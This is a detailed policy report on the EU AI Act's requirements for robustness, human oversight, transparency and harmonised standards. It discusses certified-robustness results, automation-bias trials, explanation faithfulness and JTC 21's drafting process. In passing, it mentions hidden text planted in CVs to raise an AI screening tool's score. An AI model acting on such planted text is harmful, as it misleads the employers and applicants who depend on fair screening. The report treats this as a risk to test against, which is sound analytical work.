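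Researchers report certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and for which its answer provably stays the same within a given distance of the image. The 2019 smoothing results are still a useful comparison for a newer approach, *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). Its network limits how fast the output can change as the input changes, so the top answer's lead over the others directly gives a safe distance. This requires no random sampling, so the guarantee is not subject to chance. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 categories, and CIFAR-10 contains tiny pictures in ten.

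| Model and images | Certified distance | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, ImageNet | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| Cohen and colleagues, ImageNet | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| Cohen and colleagues, ImageNet | 3.0 | 44% | 12% |
| Hu and colleagues, ImageNet | 0.14 | 57% | 41% |
| Hu and colleagues, ImageNet | 1.0 | 41% | 22% |
| Hu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 93% | 82% |
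| Hu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 93% | 56% |

At a distance of 1.0, the 2026 network is eight points better than an earlier network of its type, but it still certifies fewer images than smoothing did in 2019. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports nearly a tenfold increase in the speed of smoothing. Methods that verify a network exactly, without sampling, mostly work only on models much smaller than those in practical use. Smoothing was designed for systems that choose from a fixed set of answers, so it does not carry over directly to a system that writes an assessment of a job applicant.

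Models look more robust when measured by actual attacks than by certified accuracy. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of software that detects break-ins on computer networks, tested robustness exceeded certified accuracy in every comparison, by up to 30 percentage points. Part of this gap arises because the tests included only inputs that the software had classified correctly before the attack. The attacks were also prepared on a different model, and an attacker who knew the real one might do better. In general, robustness can be lower than tests indicate, because testers may miss a better attack, or higher than a certificate guarantees, because the proof assumes the worst case.

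Test results also become weaker evidence of robustness as new attacks appear. Cullen and colleagues describe years in which researchers repeatedly published defences that others then broke with new attacks. If a provider tested its detector against every attack known in 2025, those results are weaker evidence in 2027, even if the detector has not changed.

### The trade-off with accuracy

The models in the table that withstand larger changes are less accurate on unaltered images. Cohen and colleagues added more noise to certify larger distances, and accuracy fell from 67% to 44%. Hu and colleagues trained a separate ImageNet model for each of the two distances, and the model for the larger distance was 16 percentage points less accurate.

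Nolte and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether this trade-off is unavoidable. The newest results suggest that better models and more data can reduce it. When Hu and colleagues enlarged their ImageNet model from one to two billion parameters, its ordinary and certified accuracy both rose by about one point. On CIFAR-10, a larger model at first gained ordinary accuracy but lost certified accuracy at the largest distance. Adding artificial training images then improved both. Part of the trade-off therefore comes from current methods, but providers cannot assume that it will disappear.

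Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity together, so the provider has to decide how much of one to give up for another. Suppose protecting the tuberculosis detector against altered images would lower its ordinary recall from 92% to 80%. It would then miss 24 more of every 200 sick patients, even if no one ever attacked it. Blocking access to the image files would protect patients better. The same loss of accuracy might be acceptable in a border-control system that checks photographs supplied by travellers, who have both the means and a motive to alter them.

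### Sector-specific standards under a general one

The ISO/IEC 24029 series gives providers limited help with such decisions. Its first part, a technical report, describes three ways to assess neural networks: statistical comparison of performance before and after a change, formal proof, and experiment combined with expert judgement. The second part covers formal methods in more detail, and a planned third part should cover attacks and distribution shift. The series addresses only neural networks and treats them much the same whatever their use. The unfinished work on European robustness standards has also focused on rules that apply to all sectors.

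Tamponi and colleagues propose layered standards. A general standard would set out common principles and terms, and a standard for each field would list the disturbances that matter there, with their causes and possible remedies. The European standards organisations would also maintain a repository of current tests, metrics and benchmarks, to which providers could contribute their own methods and experience. A radiology standard might then require tests on several makes of scanner and on patients with HIV, so the provider of the tuberculosis detector could no longer test only on the new scanner.

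The Commission's request to the standards organisations supports this to some extent. The Commission asks for specifications for particular uses where relevant, and for at least a range of technical options. But its Joint Research Centre prefers a small number of general requirements, with sector-specific ones only where strictly necessary. General standards are quicker to write and easier to maintain, which matters because the programme is already late. With sector-specific standards, a small company that sells to hospitals, banks and schools might also have to buy and follow several documents.

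Tamponi and colleagues answer that sector standards built on a common base would not fragment the rules. That leaves open who would pay for the extra work and how to stop providers from submitting tests that favour their own products. The repository's newest methods would also be for information only. A provider that replaced an older method in a harmonised standard with one of these could lose the presumption of conformity on that point, so it would have a reason to keep the older method.

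A survey by Owotogbe and colleagues suggests which parts of a robustness audit could remain general. They drew 43 requirements from 74 studies and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. Of these, 41 received strong support, and the practitioners' comments led to one more requirement, on components from outside suppliers. Nobody has yet tried the list in a real audit. It is useful because it specifies what every audit must define and record, while the choice of tests can vary from one system to another.

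Since July 2026, an addition to Article 40 has required the Commission to request standards that help companies comply jointly with the Act and the product-safety laws in Annex I. This could lead to some sector standards, such as a robustness standard for medical devices, including the tuberculosis detector. None of those laws covers recruitment software, so the provider of a CV-screening tool may still have to decide for itself whether to test for misspelt job titles, unfamiliar foreign degrees or hidden text meant to raise a score.

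## Human oversight and transparency

If hidden text in a CV misleads a screening tool, a recruiter who reads the application may still notice. Article 14 of the AI Act relies on such people to deal with risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

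- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system safely

The provider can build oversight measures into the system, such as a warning beside an uncertain score. It can also specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a second reader for borderline applications. The Act requires a second person only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law may exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities from this requirement.

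Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but remains free to organise its own staff. Neither Article 26 nor Article 14, which covers human oversight, sets a minimum time per case. If an employer gave one recruiter 400 rejections a day to check, an authority would have to argue that the recruiter lacked the "necessary support".

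### Errors caught and correct outputs spoiled

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) calls oversight effective if it reliably reduces the risks of using a system. The paper treats oversight as a signal detection problem, in which a person has to tell faulty outputs from sound ones. Two rates describe how well the person does this. The catch rate is the share of the system's errors that the overseer corrects, and the spoil rate is the share of its correct outputs that the overseer overrides.

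Suppose a screening tool sorts 1,000 applications into "interview" and "reject" and gets 900 right. Three recruiters oversee it in different ways.

| Recruiter | Errors corrected, out of 100 | Correct outputs spoiled, out of 900 | Correct decisions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Overrides often | 60 | 90 | 870 |
| Overrides selectively | 40 | 9 | 931 |

The recruiter who overrides often catches the most errors but lowers accuracy from 90% to 87%. If a is the system's accuracy, c the catch rate and s the spoil rate, oversight raises accuracy only if

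(1 − a) × c > a × s

When a tool is 90% accurate, an overseer improves accuracy only if the catch rate is more than nine times the spoil rate. At 99%, it must be more than 99 times as high. Even the selective recruiter would then make the results worse, correcting about four errors but spoiling about ten correct outputs. As a provider makes its tool more accurate, it becomes harder for an overseer to improve the results.

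As with the melanoma detectors, the comparison changes if some errors do more harm than others. If the 60 corrected errors were all rejections of suitable applicants, and the 90 correct outputs that were wrongly changed all led to unnecessary interviews, the frequent overrider would do less harm than the tool alone as long as a wrongful rejection is more than 1.5 times as harmful as an unnecessary interview.

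To measure both rates, a tester needs cases with known answers, including enough planted errors to estimate the catch rate with some certainty. The test should resemble ordinary work, because someone who encounters an error in every second case is probably more alert than someone who encounters one a week.

### Do people improve the systems they oversee?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

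The result depended on who was stronger. When people outperformed the AI, adding the AI improved on both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one study the same participant pool worked with equally accurate AI on two tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

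With the hotel reviews, people introduced more errors into the AI's answers than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust their own judgement over the AI's.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore had AI agents search for and analyse studies of generative AI, and found 420 suitable papers. As in the earlier experiments, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons with people alone also included the AI alone. Results varied widely between experiments, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process.

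The relevant comparison for Article 14 is between the system with an overseer and the system without one. Evidence that doctors diagnose better with AI does not show that doctors make the AI safer. Average scores for accuracy or speed also do not show whether an overseer would stop a discriminatory decision.

In a discrimination study by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a biased AI. The participants followed the advice in 55% of cases and were as likely to follow the biased AI as the fair one. In its account of the study, the EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination. The fair AI did reduce gender bias, so in this experiment improving the system helped more than relying on the overseer.

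### Automation bias among trained experts

Someone who accepts a wrong AI output might have made the same mistake without it. To isolate automation bias, researchers can record a person's judgement before and after they see the AI's advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists working with AI, describes the usual measure, which is the number of cases where a person abandons a correct first judgement because of wrong advice.

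*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan that compared two randomly chosen groups of doctors. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI and assessed six fictitious patients. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. One group received sound advice. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the other group's advice on three of the six cases. The newsletter AI-Rx gives average scores of 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. If the whole difference arose in the three flawed cases, scores on those cases were about 23 points lower.

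The trial shows that trained doctors remain vulnerable. It does not show that training is useless, because it had no untrained group.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a change to the interface instead. Of 72 doctors with AI training, some saw only ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, half of which contained serious errors. The others also saw the model's general accuracy and, for each case, a rating and a traffic-light signal calculated from three other language models. The doctors who saw these warnings scored significantly higher. Such warnings are weakest when all the models make the same mistake, which Kelly and colleagues found to be common.

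*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviews nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four had experts working on realistic tasks, while many of the others used paid online workers with little reason to check the advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's errors when doing so took extra work. Recruiters are therefore likely to correct fewer errors if their employer lets them approve an AI's rejection with one click but requires a written justification to override it.

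### The duty to enable awareness

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias (*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025). It names only automation bias and omits algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. A provider worried about Article 14 might fill its interface with warnings and push recruiters to override the system frequently, which lowered accuracy in the example.

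Laux and Ruschemeier also note that the Act expressly requires only the provider to enable awareness of automation bias, although the bias also depends on workload, fatigue, training and accountability, which the deployer controls. They therefore argue that the "necessary" training and support in Article 26 should include measures against the bias. They also argue that a provider cannot comply merely by adding a notice to the manual, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

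Enforcing the duty is difficult because one mistaken approval does not prove bias. An authority would need to examine many decisions or have an expert review the working conditions and the logs. If the time stamps showed that a recruiter approved 200 rejections at four seconds each, the expert could reasonably infer that nobody had read the applications.

It is sometimes unclear what an overseer should have decided. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example in which a provider treats a hiring tool as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the most successful group's. The tool then selects three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%, which is below the threshold. An overseer might accept the result because the gap amounts to one person. Whether that is automation bias or sound judgement depends on discrimination law, which has no such threshold.

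Laux and Ruschemeier want harmonised standards to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. The duty could then develop with the evidence, but employers would still have to turn mixed findings into working rules.

Compliance with Article 14 does not settle whether a decision counts as automated under EU data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In its SCHUFA judgment on credit scoring, the Court of Justice considered whether the score was decisive, even though a person at the bank formally made the decision. An employer could therefore train its recruiters about automation bias and still be making automated decisions if the recruiters almost always follow the score.

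### Blame without control

The policy scholar Ben Green objects that rules requiring human oversight often ask for something people cannot do. He argues that such rules make a flawed system look safe and shift the blame for harm from those who built or bought it to the person overseeing it. An earlier experiment by Green and Chen, summarised in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), supports his first claim. Participants assessed criminal defendants before trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity.

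Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, share the concern that poorly designed oversight gives people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". An extreme case is the self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg in the United States in 2018. According to The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, the car alerted its driver 0.2 seconds before the collision, after driving itself for almost twenty minutes. A safety plan that depends on the driver watching the road all that time is weak, even though the driver could have done so.

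Overseers may also lack the power to act. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), gives the example of the algorithm that set British school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm.

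The Act partly addresses Green's objection by placing duties on the provider and the employer rather than the individual recruiter, though an employer could still discipline the recruiter. Assigning these duties does not show that the oversight works, which is why Green would require evidence of that before an agency uses an algorithm. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a test that could provide such evidence. Overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect and correct its errors. The test is more informative than a checklist but expensive, and a provider may have to repeat it when the software or the staff change.

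Defenders of oversight can reply that it has purposes other than accuracy. A rejected applicant may want to explain a career break to someone who can change the decision, and may reasonably feel that being judged by a machine alone is degrading. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may allow some human error so that people continue to make the decisions. On this view, oversight protects people's dignity and their ability to challenge decisions (contestability), even if it does not improve accuracy.

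Giving applicants a hearing is a good reason to have a person available, but a recruiter who approves every recommendation the tool makes gives nobody a hearing. This reason supports review after a complaint more strongly than routine approval beforehand. In a review, the applicant can supply facts that neither the tool nor the first recruiter had, which may also improve accuracy. An authority could measure how well reviews work by checking how many complaints receive a fresh assessment and how often the reviewer corrects a wrong decision.

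### Instructions for deployers, explanations for applicants

Human oversight depends on information about the system. *Article 13* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce it, and must also cover foreseeable risks, oversight measures and maintenance. Where appropriate, they must give the system's performance for particular groups of people.

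A provider could test whether its instructions are "comprehensible" by giving them to fifty recruiters and asking what a score of 80 means. If the score only ranks applicants, but many recruiters said it meant an 80% chance of being suitable, the instructions would have failed. Punzi and colleagues warn that a provider building recruitment software on another firm's language model may itself lack technical information about that model, which makes it hard for the employer to oversee the system.

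Applicants do not receive these instructions, but Article 86 gives them a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the explanation must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to decisions based on the high-risk systems in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

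Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems. The July 2026 amendment did not postpone it, and it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. One way to test this is to show applicants explanations of decisions that contain known mistakes and count how many find the mistake.

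### Readable and faithful explanations

An explanation is readable if its audience understands it, and faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output. Suppose a tool marks down applicants with career breaks but gives each of them the reason "too little experience". This explanation is readable but not faithful. Many applicants would accept it and might seek experience that would not help them, and it would hide possible discrimination. Article 86 does not mention faithfulness, though a court could hardly call a false explanation "meaningful".

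Neither readers' reported satisfaction nor their willingness to follow the advice can reveal the problem. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and others in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether these were right or wrong. The first of two analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect, while the second found larger gains over people working alone when explanations were provided. Neither analysis measured whether the explanations accurately described the model.

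Evidence that an explanation is faithful has to come from the model's behaviour. A tester could take 200 CVs that the tool rejected for "too little experience" and change one thing at a time. If adding three years of experience raised the average score by one point, but removing the career break without changing total experience raised it by fourteen, the explanation would be misleading. The tester should compare scores as well as decisions, because an applicant with two separate grounds for rejection stays rejected when only one is removed.

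Another test is to train a copy of the model to penalise a known feature, such as a particular postcode, and check whether that feature appears in the explanations. The tester then knows the true cause, although an explanation method that finds this planted cause may still miss subtler ones. For a simple tool that adds up points for listed qualifications, the calculation itself can serve as the explanation. A language model's written reasons are further output from the same model, so their fluency is not evidence that they describe how it reached the score.

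An accurate explanation of the model may still misdescribe the employer's decision. If a recruiter opened only the top twenty applications, a letter telling the applicant ranked 63rd that the recruiter had "carefully considered" the application would be false, even if it explained the score accurately. The employer's logs could show which applications the recruiter opened.

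## Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

The AI Act leaves providers to decide how accurate their systems must be, which changes the systems must withstand and how many errors human overseers should catch. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply methods for making these decisions, and a system that conforms to such a standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers. The EU has regulated products in this way since 1985.

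### From a request to the Official Journal

In February 2026 the European Commission described the process in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. For the AI Act it has six steps:

1. The Commission requests standards. It sent a first request in 2023 and a revised one in 2025. According to the JRC, the Commission's research centre, the work covers ten subjects.
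2. A committee drafts them. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee, JTC 21, whose experts write the text. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers, but they neither draft nor vote.
3. The finished draft goes to public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body.
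4. The national bodies vote, and CEN and CENELEC ratify and publish the standard.
5. The Commission assesses the standard against the Act and its own request.
6. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal. Only then does the standard have legal effect.

*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that, in a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. A clause saying that providers "should" test their tool on every group of applicants therefore recommends this testing but does not require it. Each standard has an Annex Z, which matches its clauses to the legal provisions they support.

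The Commission's own staff assess the standards for the AI Act, using the checklist of the consultants it hires to do this for many other laws. Under that checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and give objectively verifiable results. In a trial in February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and the way they fitted together. The Commission also rejected an existing international standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, for the Act's duty of quality management because its aim and concept of risk differ from the Act's.

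### What the presumption covers and how to rebut it

The presumption extends only to the requirements that a cited standard covers. A company that follows a standard on record-keeping therefore gains no presumption that its CV-screening tool is accurate. The European Commission notes in its request that a provider can follow part of a standard and gain the presumption for that part.

Bisconti and Galisai describe the effect as a shift in the burden of evidence. The provider can refer to a shared method that the Commission has already accepted, instead of justifying its own method in detail. A provider that does not follow the standard may still comply with the Act, but it has to show this by other means.

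Suppose a future standard on accuracy requires tests on at least 300 suitable applicants. An authority could defeat the presumption by showing that the company tested only 80 and so did not follow the standard. It could also accept that the company followed the standard but show that the tool's accuracy is not "appropriate" because it misses a quarter of suitable applicants in use. The second argument is harder to win because the Act sets no figure for accuracy and the authority would be contesting evidence produced by a method that the Commission had approved. Article 82 also lets authorities require measures against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

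A member state or the European Parliament can also object to the standard itself. The Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it. Unlike a successful case against one company, a withdrawal removes the presumption for every provider that relied on the standard.

### One standard cited, the rest in preparation

The first standard to complete the process was EN 18286:2026, which supports Article 17's requirement that providers of high-risk systems have a quality management system. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. No other awaited standard had appeared when the European Parliament updated its briefing that month.

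*AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), a list from Luxembourg's standards authorities, showed most of the others under development in July 2026 but included no general document on accuracy or robustness. DIN's project records cover both subjects and give more recent information on some of the others.

| Subject | Document | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited in October 2026 |
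| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft sent out for comment in May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Under development in July 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Draft, German edition dated January 2027 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Draft, German edition dated September 2026 |
| Accuracy | EN 18229-4 | New project, August 2026 |
| Robustness | EN 18229-5 | New project, August 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Under development in July 2026 |
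| Bias | prEN 18283 | Under development in July 2026 |
| Quality of datasets | prEN 18284 | Under development in July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Under development in July 2026 |

Standards work on accuracy and robustness, the two subjects closest to engineering reliability, is among the least advanced. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* shows that JTC 21 first planned a single "trustworthiness framework" covering logging, transparency, oversight, accuracy and robustness. JTC 21 later divided the framework into parts, and in May 2025 DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* listed accuracy and robustness together as Part 2. That part now deals with transparency, although DIN still lists the draft under its old title. Accuracy and robustness became Parts 4 and 5, and DIN dates both new projects to 4 August 2026.

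EN 18286 gives a rough guide to how long the remaining steps take. Its draft entered public enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI, and the Commission cited the standard 349 days later. At that pace, a draft would have to enter enquiry by about 18 December 2026 to be cited by 2 December 2027, when the high-risk rules start to apply to recruitment tools. The risk management draft entered enquiry well before that date. The accuracy and robustness standards would need to go from new project to finished draft in about four months, or get through the later steps faster than EN 18286 did. There is little reason to expect this, since the JRC reports that JTC 21's members often struggled to agree even on which standards to write and what each should contain.

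Portail Qualité lists a European draft on evaluating computer vision, and international drafts on measuring the performance of classifiers and language-processing systems. A provider could use these to choose metrics in the meantime, but they would give it no presumption of conformity unless the Commission cited them.

### From a well-run company to a reliable system

EN 18286 concerns the way a company works. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control of a system's life cycle, and declares that it "changes everything". CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), which carries the view of the consumer organisation ANEC, promises consumers stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI. ANEC's experts helped to write the standard. The promise depends on a chain of reasoning:

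1. A company follows the standard.
2. Authorities therefore presume that it has the quality management system that Article 17 requires.
3. A company with such a system tests its software and corrects the faults it finds.
4. Its software therefore makes few errors.

The second step follows from the law, and the third is likely if staff use the procedures, but the fourth does not follow. A company could test its CV-screening tool as planned, record that the tool misses 30% of suitable applicants with foreign degrees, and find no way to improve it. The quality management system would have worked as intended, but whether the company may sell the tool would depend on Articles 9, 10 and 15, for which EN 18286 gives no presumption of conformity.

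Under the Commission's checklist, the requirements in a harmonised standard should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company. A standard on quality management can hardly meet that criterion, because Article 17 itself regulates the company. But accuracy and robustness are properties of the product, so the Commission would have grounds to send back drafts on those subjects if they required providers only to have a testing procedure.

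Good procedures are still valuable. A company that must record each fault and its cause is less likely to repeat it. Procedures also make evidence easier to audit. Bisconti and Galisai want providers to link every hazard to a control and every control to a test, so that an assessor can follow the file without asking the provider for an explanation. Safety engineers rely on similar methods for software whose failure rate they cannot establish, but a screening tool's miss rate is easier to measure, because anyone with a few hundred realistic applications and sound judgements of who is suitable can estimate it directly.

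An invented example shows how much each kind of evidence might add. Suppose 40% of all screening tools exceed an agreed miss rate, but only 20% of those made by companies that follow the standard do. Suppose also that an independent test passes 95% of tools within the limit and 10% of those that exceed it.

| What the employer knows | Chance that the tool exceeds the limit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% |
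| The company follows the standard | 20% |
| The tool passed the test | 7% |
| Both | 3% |

On these figures, the test is much more informative than the company's procedures. But suppose companies run the test themselves and pick favourable data, so that half of the tools that exceed the limit pass. A pass alone would then leave a 26% chance that the tool exceeds the limit, compared with 20% for a tool from a company known only to follow the standard. Procedures that stop staff from picking favourable data therefore make the test more informative.

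### The case for reproducible checks

Bisconti and Galisai accept that JTC 21 has a hard task. A test method belongs in a standard only if independent laboratories can apply it and get consistent results, and an AI model can give different outputs for the same input. Developers can make the output repeatable by keeping the hardware, the software versions and the "seed" (a number that determines the software's random choices) constant, but these conditions may not resemble those in which the model is used.

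Their solution is to define reproducibility as the stability of a measured property, such as a miss rate, instead of requiring identical outputs. A standard could require the provider to:

- measure the property once with a fixed seed and fixed versions
- measure it again while changing conditions as real use would, for example with noisy inputs, reworded text or different hardware
- report confidence intervals and how much the result varied between runs
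- declare which parts of the system behave randomly
- supply a packaged test environment, so that outsiders can repeat the tests

Suppose a screening tool misses 40 of 1,000 suitable applicants in a first test. In five more runs with different seeds it misses between 36 and 45, and when testers reword the CVs without changing their content it misses 90. If the standard allowed a change of one percentage point, the tool would be stable across runs but not across wordings. Another laboratory could repeat both tests and expect to reach the same verdict, even if the tool rejected different people each time. Such a limit would give the Act's duty to "perform consistently" a measurable meaning, though a looser one than identical treatment of identical CVs.

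The one-point limit is the part most open to objection. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a general standard cannot set meaningful limits for every sector, because a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They would leave the figures to sector-specific standards, but there may never be one for recruitment. They propose a design for such checks but do not report a trial of it.

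A reproducible result can still be wrong, because every laboratory that uses the same biased labels will repeat the same mistake. A standard would therefore have to regulate where the labels come from as well as how the test runs. Reproducible checks let an outsider find a provider's errors or exaggerations without having to trust its paperwork.

### Who writes the standards

Any limit on a miss rate determines how much harm job applicants must accept. That decision falls either to the experts of a private organisation, if JTC 21 sets a limit, or to each provider for its own product, if it does not. The consumer organisation BEUC does not want standards bodies to define ethical values and fundamental rights (*For a standardisation governance act*, 2024). The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, observes that the standards JTC 21 has produced focus on procedure and documentation.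 It proposes a public benchmarking institute to address the questions that the committee avoids or answers inadequately.

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about the drafting of the AI standards. It argued that a few large companies dominate the work, and asked for experts' affiliations, consultants' clients and meeting minutes to be published. The Commission replied that it holds no official statistics on who takes part. It cited a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts.

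That figure is weak evidence against the complaint. "Independents" may include consultants who work for technology companies, and a headcount does not reveal who writes the text. Large firms can also pay staff to attend years of meetings. But the complaint does not prove that companies shaped the standards in their favour. Proving that would require comparing the drafts with what each participant asked for, which outsiders cannot see.

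The Commission also defended the role of industry, arguing that companies have much of the technical knowledge and are the main users of the standards. It rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, which bar conflicts of interest, because they would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. That objection is fair, but it would not apply to a rule that only required participants to disclose publicly that they work for a provider.

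Groups outside industry have some influence. An association of small businesses leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU pays ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the European trade union confederation, ETUC, €366,000, for their work on all standards, including those for AI. But the national standards bodies hold the formal vote. KAN (2025), a German body concerned with workplace safety standards, has called for such groups to have stronger voting rights and to be able to participate free of charge.

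### Access to the texts and the drafting

Standards organisations fund themselves partly by selling documents. iTeh's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists EN 18286 as a paid download, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists a draft on the robustness of neural networks from €76.70. At that price, the eleven documents in the table above would cost about €850. A software company can easily afford this, but a rejected applicant who wants to know what the provider should have tested may not be able to. Copyright also prevents buyers from posting the texts online.

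Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have weakened the view that standards are merely private documents. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and expected the Commission to monitor their drafting in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org*, on 5 March 2024, it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. In a later decision on standards for medical devices, the European Commission (2024) acknowledged that people may request harmonised standards under the EU's rules on access to documents. This right is narrower than free publication, and it did not end the sale of standards.

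The Commission reads the 2024 judgment as applying only once a standard has been cited. It argues that a draft has no legal effect, so nobody has an overriding interest in seeing the draft, the minutes or the experts' contributions, and that it must protect the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC by refusing access. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter to the Commission's president, points out that the court took no position on documents about the drafting process. The judgment therefore does not require the Commission to disclose minutes and lists of participants, but it does not rule out a public interest in them either.

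The existing safeguards offer little help here. In December 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the European Commission about the missing minutes and lists of participants. The Commission replied the following month that transparency is part of the code of conduct that CEN and CENELEC read out at each meeting. Under the same code, participants may not reveal who said something that is not in the official minutes unless the speaker agrees. This rule may help experts speak freely, but it also makes it harder to trace a clause to the company that proposed it. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which reports on the work for a general audience, refers readers to their national standards body for details because all ongoing projects are confidential.

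The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 without a finding of maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it is working to involve civil society more. She also encouraged the Commission to use its existing means to make the bodies' procedures more transparent and made several suggestions, but left it to the Commission to decide how much more to make public. Her office announced the outcome on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

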